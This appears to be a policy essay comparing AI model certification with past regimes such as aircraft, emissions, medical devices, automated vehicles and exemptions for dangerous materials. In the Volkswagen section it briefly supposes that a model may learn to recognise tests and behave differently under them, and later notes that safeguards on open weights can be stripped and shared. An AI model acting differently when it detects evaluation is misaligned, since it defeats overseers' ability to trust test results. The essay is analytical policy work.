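| Car emissions | A model or engine family | Laboratory tests, plus road tests in Europe | A public authority, often using the maker's own results | The maker applies for a new or extended approval |
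| Medical devices in Europe | The maker's quality system and, for risky devices, the design | Technical files, clinical data and audits | A private body that the maker hires | The same body approves substantial changes |
| AI medical devices in the US | The device for a stated use, sometimes with a plan for future changes | Performance on test data, clinical data | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Changes within an approved plan need no new application |
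| Automated vehicles | The driving system, in stated places and conditions | A safety case, audits, tests and reports from the road | A national authority | The authority can vary, suspend or withdraw the approval |

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation authorities sort possible failures by their consequences. A failure that could destroy an airliner has to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about one in a billion flight hours. They derived this number from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, and the authorities assumed that it might have about 100 separate ways to fail catastrophically. Each one was therefore allowed

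10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Engineers calculate this figure from the known failure rates of a plane's parts, rather than by flying the plane for a billion hours. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, and a fully independent backup is equally reliable, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

Aviation authorities don't certify a failure rate for software, the aircraft component most like an AI model. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could test flight software for long enough to establish one, so authorities check how carefully the maker specified, wrote and tested it. This approach, which is closer to a process audit, has worked well, but the programs do a few fixed jobs and engineers can read them line by line.

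### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a plane it had approved in 1967. Larger engines had changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

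In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds too, judging that this added no serious hazard. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups of staff, which made it hard for anyone there to understand the revised system.

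Boeing had classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one failure in 100,000 hours. If 400 planes each fly eight hours a day, that is one failure a month. The "catastrophic" category would allow one in about 850 years. In choosing the milder category, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. But a congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

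The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. There are decent reasons to delegate, since the maker knows its aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough engineers to repeat all the work. But delegation depends on the maker telling the agency bad news. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the expansion of MCAS, a deception that kept the system out of the manuals American airlines gave their pilots.

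Boeing put the failure in the wrong category, and a late change didn't lead to a thorough second review. These were the weak points, not the billion-hour target. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by certifying a chatbot and then adding email access or a longer memory as a routine update.

Officials were also slow to use their power to ground the plane. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, for 20 months. Certification has become much slower since. The Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the largest version, the MAX 10, was approved in October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing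 unveiled it. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Regulators can apply what they learn from a new model to planes that airlines already own.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that it meets pollution limits. The agency relied largely on laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected these tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut back on them on the road, where the EPA found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.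 Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Researchers outside the certification system discovered the excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

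After an outside measurement exposed the problem, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that hardly helped. It confessed in September 2015 because regulators had refused to certify its 2016 models without an explanation.

The European Union was already preparing on-road tests and phased them in from September 2017. A technician attaches instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, country roads and a motorway. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times its laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer for a diesel with a limit of 80. Regulators later cut the multiple to 1.1. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls, and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

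The closest equivalent to a road test for a language model is monitoring real conversations, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Cars are an easier case, though, for two reasons. Instruments can measure nitrogen oxides directly, but somebody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible, whereas a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

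### The PIP implants

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than minimal risk. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired one of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and the implant's design. PIP then filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its application. Roughly 300,000 women received PIP implants.

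TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors didn't test finished implants or check the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. French officials found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was poisonous.

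Injured women then sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act on any sign that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU's newer medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

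AI certifiers should find this kind of substitution easier to catch if they have access to the model. Two silicone gels can look alike, but a substituted model would have a different cryptographic hash. With a hosted service, however, customers see only the model's answers. A developer could get a certificate for one model and serve a cheaper one during busy hours, and only someone with access to the company's servers could check reliably. A certifier of hosted models would therefore need the right to make surprise visits, which TÜV Rheinland never made.

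### Approving changes in advance

In both the MAX and PIP cases, certifiers didn't properly examine changes to the product. Requiring a new approval for every significant change could address this, but it works badly for software that improves with new data. If each update takes months to approve, the developer will either stop updating the product or describe its updates as insignificant.

Congress gave the FDA another option in December 2022. The maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices calls for three parts:

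1. **A description of the changes.** The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. **A protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will inform users.
3. **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. Suppose a program finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as each version still finds at least 94 percent of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. If the maker wants the program to find tumors as well, it has to apply again, because that would be a new use.

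This is probably the most useful model for an AI certificate that has to stay valid through updates, though it's too new to have much of a safety record. It would suit a filter for cyberattack requests quite well, since the developer could promise a minimum blocking rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. It would work much less well for a general-purpose model, because no plan could list every behavior to recheck after retraining. Retraining an X-ray program affects one task that the maker can measure, but retraining a chatbot might improve its medical advice and also make it easier to manipulate in Portuguese.

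### Certifying a driver that is a machine

Automated driving is the closest precedent, because the authority has to judge how a learned system will behave in unscripted situations. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is "capable" of traveling "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or watching the road. The capability being tested is good behavior, so an approval is in effect a behavioral certificate. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic offense. The standard is therefore statistical, but it has no numerical threshold.

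The Act would produce an unusually complete certificate. Each authorization must specify the places and circumstances it covers, how the self-driving feature turns on and off, and whether a person must be ready to take over. A named company must keep the vehicle up to the standard for as long as it is authorized, and must have the money and competence to do so. The government can demand information from that company, suspend an authorization while it investigates a suspected problem, and withdraw one over a single traffic offense.

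Lawmakers set the safety standard at the level of "careful and competent" human drivers or better. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply that standard, explains that it is higher than the average driver's level, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Officials considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for now because British trials are too small to yield statistically meaningful results, local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and a crash rate becomes known only after the vehicles are on the road.

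Instead, the department drafted ten principles about behavior. For example, vehicles should anticipate hazards, act predictably, obey instructions from emergency services, and stay within the conditions they were designed for. Regulators can draw on a century of experience in judging human drivers to interpret principles that may otherwise sound vague. The Dutch vehicle authority, for instance, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. No comparable examiner exists for a system that writes contracts, gives medical advice and searches software for flaws.

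The department also cites real-world research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. That is a large effect, but Waymo was studying its own cars, and the distance is well short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. The London Assembly Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it was unconvinced that results from American cities would necessarily carry over to London's streets. The concern is reasonable, and one of the draft principles requires comparisons with human drivers to use similar places and circumstances.

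### The UN regulation

A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety case:** The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Audit:** An auditor examines how the company manages safety over the system's whole life.
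- **Tests:** The manufacturer uses simulation, a test track and real roads, and has to show that its simulations are credible.
- **Reports from use:** The manufacturer monitors its vehicles after sale and reports on their performance, and each vehicle records safety data.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN meeting records, shows one of the drafting group's leaders telling delegates that the rules depend more on the safety case, the management system and later reports than on strict tests with a pass mark. This approach is a sensible answer to the weakness of fixed tests, but it also gives the manufacturer a lot of influence. Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, each manufacturer would explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and no method would count as better by default. An authority without strong experts of its own could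 end up as dependent on the manufacturer as the FAA was on Boeing.

The drafters are still adding to the rules. In October the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Unlike human drivers, who make mistakes separately, thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. This problem is even greater for a widely used language model. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned that they weren't a "definitive validation" of the technology.

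None of this amounts to a track record yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on July 30. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. A parallel text covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, each of these countries is expected to start bringing the text into its own law but can decline if it gives its reasons. The EU has had separate approval rules since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

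The British government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved the safety principles. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects them to go before Parliament in 2027, and Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarizes parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full system. The government opened a separate permit route for driverless passenger services in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, run by Wayve and Uber, uses ordinary private hire licenses, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026).

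A four-year legal review preceded the Act and ended in January 2022, so Britain will have spent about nine years working out how to certify one activity that it already tests in humans. Frontier AI developers replace their models every few months and would seek certificates covering thousands of activities.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Certification has worked best for products with limited uses. An airliner carries people between airports within known limits of weight, speed and weather, and an automated vehicle can be confined to one city. But people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Developers can give a certifier something definite to examine by building a narrower product, such as a tax assistant that can't open files or run code.

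Certifiers also need either a theory of how the product fails or a long record of failures. They have both for aircraft, because engineers can calculate when a wing will bend, and a new airliner resembles older ones closely enough for their accident records to be useful. Certifiers don't have either for language models. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that models often pass a test by using accidental patterns in the questions, without being able to do the task the test was meant to measure. Developers do have enormous logs of past conversations, but a record of one model's failures may be little help in predicting those of its successor, which can have new abilities and fail in new ways.

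Reporting after sale is easier to fix, because it mostly requires a law and an office to receive reports. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* contrasts AI with aviation, where reporting accidents is mandatory, and with medicines, whose makers must track side effects. The United States has no general equivalent for AI, only state rules such as California's for frontier developers. Stoica, who co-founded several AI companies, would add legal protection for companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly. This could help, since Boeing and Volkswagen both had strong reasons not to disclose their problems.

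A hosted model is easier to recall than any of the older products. Surgeons had to operate to remove PIP implants, and Volkswagen had to bring in millions of cars, but Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 soon after it got the government's letter. It could also repair the service for everyone at once. A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot recall them.

### Didn't early aviation lack all this too?

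Supporters of AI certification can reply that aviation certification also began with little knowledge. In 1927 officials had no long accident record, no one-in-a-billion safety target and a poor understanding of how metal wears out. As late as 1952, Britain certified the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, without knowing how quickly repeated changes in cabin pressure would crack its fuselage. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. The government withdrew the plane's certificate, and investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly until it split. Manufacturers around the world changed their designs as a result. Supporters can therefore argue that certification helped create the knowledge it now depends on, and that regulators who wait for a complete theory of language models will never start collecting the evidence.

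This is a good argument for starting to certify AI products now, particularly narrow ones, and for making developers report failures, but a weaker one for lifting other restrictions in the meantime. Engineers could learn from early aviation disasters because each one was limited to a single aircraft and left wreckage to study. The first failure of a safeguard against biological weapons could kill far more people than the 56 who died in the two Comet crashes.

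The comparison also leaves out deliberate misuse. A type certificate covers failures of the aircraft, not hijackers who use it as a weapon. Governments deal with hijackers by screening passengers, locking cockpit doors and controlling who may fly. A car's approval likewise doesn't cover a driver who steers into a crowd. The Volkswagen and PIP cases involved deliberate deception, but by manufacturers, which regulators could inspect, fine and prosecute. Much of the worry about frontier models is about customers who want to use them to do harm, and none of these certificates was designed to stop such customers.

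## When does the law license a dangerous item, and when does it exempt a safer version?

To prevent misuse of plutonium, plague bacteria or machine guns, governments usually restrict who may have them. Sometimes, though, officials exempt a version that its maker has shown to be hard to misuse. These exemptions are the closest legal precedents for letting a certificate replace a capability-based restriction.

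### Why a promise isn't enough for plutonium or plague

Anyone in the United States needs a license to possess plutonium or enriched uranium, whatever they plan to do with it. The security rules get stricter with quantity. The strictest, which include armed guards, start at 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of what the International Atomic Energy Agency considers roughly enough for a bomb. An owner's promise to use the material peacefully isn't enough, because someone else could steal it and because officials can't wait for a first violation to find out whether the promise was sincere.

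American law once let people possess dangerous pathogens on something close to a promise. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because possessing the bacteria was legal. Congress ordered controls on transfers the next year, and in 2002 it criminalized possessing listed pathogens without registering. Laboratories now have to secure their samples, and the FBI checks everyone with access. The government considers how people behave in addition to restricting possession.

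Regulators let laboratories keep some weakened strains of controlled pathogens without registering. One is the Sterne strain of anthrax, which farmers use in livestock vaccines. It lacks the genes for the capsule that protects the bacterium from an animal's immune system. If someone restores an exempt strain's virulence, it becomes a controlled pathogen again.

This precedent matters for AI because bacteria, like software, can be copied from a single sample. Regulators exempted the Sterne strain because it lacks something it would need to be dangerous. A model trained without hazardous data resembles the Sterne strain more closely than a model trained to refuse does.

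### The license behind a smoke detector

Many smoke detectors contain about a third of a microgram of americium-241, a radioactive metal. The federal rule *Gas and aerosol detectors containing byproduct material* (eCFR) lets people own these detectors without a license, as long as the company that made or first distributed them had one.

Owners of these detectors once needed a license. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed the exemption in the late 1960s, companies were distributing about 30,000 detectors a year, almost all for use outside homes. The commission planned to tell users that they no longer needed a license once the manufacturer had shown that its detector met the new safety criteria.

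To get its license, a manufacturer has to describe the detector's design and expected life, estimate the radiation doses people might receive, and test prototypes under both normal and severe conditions, according to the eCFR. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC, also evaluates and registers the product. The safety criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) become stricter as the possible harm increases:

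| Situation | Whole-body dose | How often a detector may cause a higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use and disposal | 0.005 rem a year | Unlikely |
| Failure of the shielding or other safety features | 0.5 rem | About once a year per 10,000 detectors |
| More serious failure | 15 rem | About once a year per million detectors |

For comparison, Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. If companies distributed ten million detectors, the guidelines would allow up to 1,000 failures a year above the middle limit and 10 above the highest. Anthropic and the government lacked this kind of statistical guarantee, with a tolerable failure rate for each level of severity, in their dispute over Fable 5. The commission describes the rates as approximate guides, and manufacturers estimate their detectors' failure rates from the design and prototype tests. A study published by the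 NRC found that the doses from potential accidents with americium detectors were well within the criteria.

Regulators can tolerate some failures because each smoke detector contains so little americium. About 1.6 million detectors together contain the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency classes as dangerous if it isn't properly controlled.

The manufacturer also remains under supervision. It must follow approved quality controls, label every detector as radioactive, and report each year how many it has distributed. The government licenses a few companies instead of potentially millions of owners, and it still licenses the companies that handle americium in bulk.

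### Chemicals that are hard to recover

American drug law has an even closer precedent. The Drug Enforcement Administration tracks "listed chemicals", which have ordinary uses but can also be used to make illegal drugs. Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general can exempt a mixture if it can't easily be used to make an illegal drug and the listed chemical "cannot be readily recovered" from it.

Congress adopted this test after a looser rule failed. A 1988 law had exempted every chemical mixture, and traffickers soon began buying mixtures to get around the controls, according to the DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (2003). The *Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* therefore limited the exemption to mixtures that the government had specifically found hard to misuse.

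Writing the detailed rules took much longer. The DEA withdrew its first proposal in 1994 after industry objected, and tried again in 1998. In 2003 it set limits for ephedrine, which traffickers use to make methamphetamine, and five related chemicals. It had proposed exempting mixtures with up to 2 percent ephedrine, but raised the limit to 5 percent after manufacturers of dietary supplements complained about the burden. Until then, it treated all mixtures as exempt, so the loophole that Congress wanted to close in 1993 stayed open for almost another decade.

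The 5 percent exemption lasted about four years. In 2004 the FDA banned the supplements that had been the exemption's main justification, because they endangered users. Legitimate demand for the weak mixtures fell, but the DEA's *Elimination of Exemptions for Chemical Mixtures* (2008) reports a growing number of requests to import them. Police had also found such material in illegal drug laboratories. The DEA ended the exemption in 2007, though companies could still trade in the mixtures if they registered and kept records.

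Whether a concentration is safe thus depends partly on who is buying. The DEA had more reason to suspect that buyers wanted the mixtures to make drugs, even though the mixtures hadn't become easier to process. An AI certificate could similarly lose its justification if a model's legitimate users stopped using it and the remaining users were mostly attackers.

The limits also vary by chemical. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exempt chemical mixtures*, a mixture can contain up to 20 percent hydrochloric acid and remain exempt, while several ingredients for fentanyl aren't exempt at any concentration. The stricter rule for fentanyl ingredients makes sense because a few milligrams of fentanyl can kill someone.

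A manufacturer whose product exceeds a limit can apply for its own exemption. Approved products include a hoof dressing, a baby cough syrup and an insole containing iodine. The eCFR's *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application* sets out conditions that would suit an AI certificate:

- The manufacturer discloses the complete composition and explains why the mixture meets the test.
- A competitor with the same formula has to apply separately.
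- The manufacturer notifies the DEA at least 30 days before selling a reformulated version. It needs a new application if the product has a different commercial use or no longer belongs to the exempt group.
- The DEA can end the exemption at any time, and the applicant has to accept this in advance.

Even a recoverability test isn't enough if people can easily combine many small units. Cold medicines with pseudoephedrine, another ingredient for methamphetamine, come in small packages, but traffickers used to send people from store to store to buy them. Since 2006 federal law has limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and required stores to check identification and record sales. The attorney general can waive the rules for a product that "cannot be used" to make methamphetamine, a stricter standard than being hard to use for that purpose.

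### Safer pills and rebuilt rifles

OxyContin tablets release oxycodone, a strong opioid, over about 12 hours. People who misused the original version often crushed the tablets to get the full dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was much harder to crush and turned into a gel in water. The FDA accepted in 2013 that the new tablets would probably reduce misuse by injection or snorting, and refused to approve generic copies of the old ones.

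The new OxyContin stayed in Schedule II, the strictest category for drugs with an accepted medical use, so patients still needed a new prescription each time. One reason is that the schedule applies to oxycodone itself, regardless of the tablet's design. A better reason is that the new design doesn't prevent people from swallowing too many tablets. A safeguard against one kind of misuse is a weak argument for lifting a restriction that also covers others.

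The safer version also apparently led many users to switch to heroin. In a 2018 study, the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 in states where more people had misused OxyContin. Similarly, someone who can't get past one AI model's safeguards can try another model, so a certifier might measure a real improvement in one product even though total harm hasn't fallen.

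Courts have had to be more precise about recoverability in gun cases. Under the U.S. Code, a machine gun is a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically with a single pull of the trigger, is designed to do so, or "can be readily restored" to do so. So a gun that can't currently fire automatically may still count as a machine gun.

*United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber* (FindLaw) is a 2006 ruling on a rifle that a dealer had welded together from the halves of a decommissioned military M-14. As sold, it fired one shot at a time. Government technicians made an identical rifle fire automatically in 45 minutes with common tools. The owner's expert thought this would take about two hours because of an extra welding step. The court accepted his estimate and still ruled that the gun was a machine gun.

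The owner also argued that nobody could "restore" the rifle to automatic fire because it had never fired automatically since the dealer built it. The court replied that the rifle's parts came from a machine gun, and that people could otherwise escape the law by cutting a machine gun in half and rebuilding it. An AI developer might make a similar argument about a model released with its safeguards already in place. Under the court's reasoning, the model's underlying capabilities would matter more than how it behaved when it was released.

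Congress never defined "readily", so courts have set the limit case by case. Another appeals court had accepted six hours. In Counsel Stack's *United States v. Larry Smith*, a 1973 case, judges accepted a full working day in a well-equipped machine shop. These rulings imply a budget of time, tools and skill, much like the B in a capability claim, but a gun owner had to wait for a lawsuit to learn what that budget was. Lawmakers writing a similar rule for AI would do better to put the budget in the statute, especially since people can retrain a model with hours of unattended computing rather than skilled work.

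### Wi-Fi routers and the cost of a software lock

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates Wi-Fi routers, and a router's owner can change how it behaves by installing new software. Routers share some radio frequencies with weather radar that helps planes avoid dangerous winds near airports. A router has to detect the radar and move to another channel, but different software could disable this function or increase the router's power.

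In 2014 the FCC began requiring manufacturers to secure the software in devices that use the 5-gigahertz bands. According to the eCFR, the security features must stop users from changing radio settings such as frequency and power beyond the approved limits. Manufacturers can choose the method, such as digital signatures that identify permitted software, but must describe it when they apply for certification. The rule doesn't specify how hard the security features must be to defeat.

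This is a behavioral certificate with a tamper-resistance requirement, and anyone can buy the certified product. The requirement also affected the many people who replace a router's built-in software, or firmware, with open-source versions such as OpenWrt, which can provide better security updates or new features. Guidance that the FCC issued in 2015 appeared to encourage manufacturers to block these versions. In November of that year, the agency's chief engineer, Julius Knapp, denied that it was requiring this, the repair company iFixit reported. But iFixit explained that locking a whole router is much easier than locking only its radio. The manufacturer TP-Link confirmed in March 2016 that it was locking the whole router.

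The FCC then partly reversed the effect through a settlement with TP-Link. It had found that some TP-Link routers had a setting that let users exceed the approved power on certain channels, according to Benton's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. TP-Link paid a $200,000 fine and agreed to work with open-source developers. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) calls the agreement to work with developers a novel provision, meant to allow third-party software while keeping the radio within its limits.

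The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the settlement but noted that manufacturers might still lock the low-level firmware that controls the radio, which would deny owners full control of their routers. TP-Link said outside developers would have to show that their software couldn't change the protected radio settings. This seems like a reasonable compromise for a router, because manufacturers can separate the radio from everything else. Nobody has found a comparably clean way to separate a language model's ability to attack software from its ability to repair it.

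The router rule also shows that a behavioral requirement can restrict more than regulators intended. If regulators punish a company for allowing too much but not for blocking too much, its cheapest option is to block everything. China addresses this problem directly by limiting how often a chatbot may refuse acceptable questions, while the FCC addressed it afterward by negotiating with one company.

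### How limits on computers and encryption aged

For decades, the American government also restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, partly because they could help design nuclear weapons. In the 1990s officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The limits depended on the country and the buyer. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, presidents raised the licensing threshold five times in less than three years:

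| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last figure is 27 times the first. Officials relaxed the limits mainly because ordinary computers were catching up with them, and a ban on widely available products would do little except hurt American companies. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a computer that the government classified as a weapon. Buyers could also connect many permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one, which a limit on each machine couldn't prevent. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

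Officials had tried to supplement the threshold with checks on behavior. From 1998, they had to visit faster computers after delivery to countries such as China. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not how people were using it. A certificate based on such visits would have been weak evidence of peaceful use.

More recent limits on AI chips had a different problem, which is that a precise threshold gives companies a target to design around. In October 2022 the government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and the other on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800, which kept the processing power of its restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, officials dropped the second limit and restricted the A800 too. A threshold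 on training compute may have the same problem.

Limits on encryption became outdated even faster. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s the government made it fairly easy to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which spies could break but ordinary people supposedly couldn't. By 1995 a French student had broken a 40-bit key in eight days using computers he had access to.

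At the end of 1996 the US government offered companies something close to a trade between capability and behavior. They could export products with 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as much work to search as 40-bit keys, if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to obtain the keys to encrypted messages. The offer lasted two years, with progress reviews every six months. Few customers wanted a product with a built-in way for governments to read their messages, and they could buy foreign products without one.

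In July 1998 EFF used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Later that year the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products to most countries without the promise. In January 2000 it dropped the limit on key length for most exports, subject to a single review. Officials had several reasons, including foreign competition and the growing need for secure online commerce, but they had not found that strong encryption was now harmless to intelligence agencies.

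The old limit caused trouble long after it ended. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still supported the weakened "export" encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. Deliberately weakening a product may protect the public from one danger but expose its users to another.

### Does one rule explain the pattern?

A simple rule would be that officials exempt a product when the danger is hard to recover from it and one unit can do only limited harm. It fits most of these cases, though not perfectly:

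| Product | How hard is the danger to recover? | Harm from one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector | Not very hard, but there is little to recover | Very small | Owners need no license |
| Exempt chemical mixture | Hard | Usually small | No federal chemical controls unless the exemption ends |
| Sterne anthrax strain | Very hard without the missing genes | Small unless someone restores its virulence | Laboratories need not register |
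| Reformulated OxyContin | Harder for snorting or injection, but no obstacle to swallowing | Can kill the user | Still in Schedule II |
| Rebuilt M-14 rifle | Hours with ordinary tools | Can kill many people | Still a machine gun |
| Wi-Fi router | Depends on the lock | Interference, usually local | Anyone can buy a certified one |

The two conditions can partly make up for each other. Americium is fairly easy to reach inside a smoke detector, but the detector contains very little of it. The full anthrax bacterium could do enormous harm, but the Sterne strain lacks part of what makes the full bacterium so dangerous. OxyContin shows that the rule also needs to cover dangers already present in the product as sold.

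"One unit" is also too narrow. Regulators need to consider how many units someone could realistically collect, which is why they limit purchases of cold medicine but not smoke detectors. A better test would measure how much harm someone could do with a stated budget for collecting and modifying the product.

This rule isn't written down anywhere, and a few selected cases can't prove it. The DEA chose its 5 percent limit partly to spare an industry extra costs, and Congress could decide to treat safer opioid tablets differently. The computer and encryption limits don't fit the rule, because officials relaxed them when they became too costly or too easy to avoid. Supporters of looser AI rules could reasonably argue that restricting a capability has become useless once it is available everywhere, but that is different from arguing that a certificate has made the model safe.

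### Where the comparison with software fails

Physical products have to be modified one at a time. If converting a rifle takes two hours, converting 1,000 rifles takes 2,000 hours. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and give everyone else the result. If removing them costs $1 million and 10,000 people share the modified model, that works out to $100 each, and later users pay almost nothing. A recoverability test for published weights therefore has to use the budget of the most capable person likely to share the result, not a typical user's budget.

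Software is also hard to divide into units small enough to be harmless. A manufacturer can put a third of a microgram of americium in each smoke detector, but every copy of a model has all of the model's abilities, and its owner can run as many copies as they have computers for. The closest equivalent to using so little americium is a smaller or more specialized model that lacks the dangerous ability.

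The DEA's power to end an exemption works partly because traffickers use up the chemicals they buy and have to order more, and suspicious orders leave a trail. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it without needing a new supply.

A hosted model fits these precedents better. Patients benefit from medical isotopes without possessing the nuclear reactor that makes them, and the reactor's operator remains licensed. A hosted model's customers likewise never hold the weights, and its developer can limit what each account receives, much as a pharmacy limits purchases of pseudoephedrine. But a single dangerous answer, unlike a tablet, can be used more than once, and it can be copied as easily as the weights.

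## Who would issue certificates, and what should one be worth?

A federal agency checks the maker's evidence before Americans can own a smoke detector without a license, but no agency has that job for AI models. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given it to private companies and protected certified developers from most injury claims. The version that became law in September 2026 creates no certificate and gives audited developers only a small advantage in court.

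### The bill that offered immunity

Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would have designated at least one private certifier for three years at a time. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not change it.

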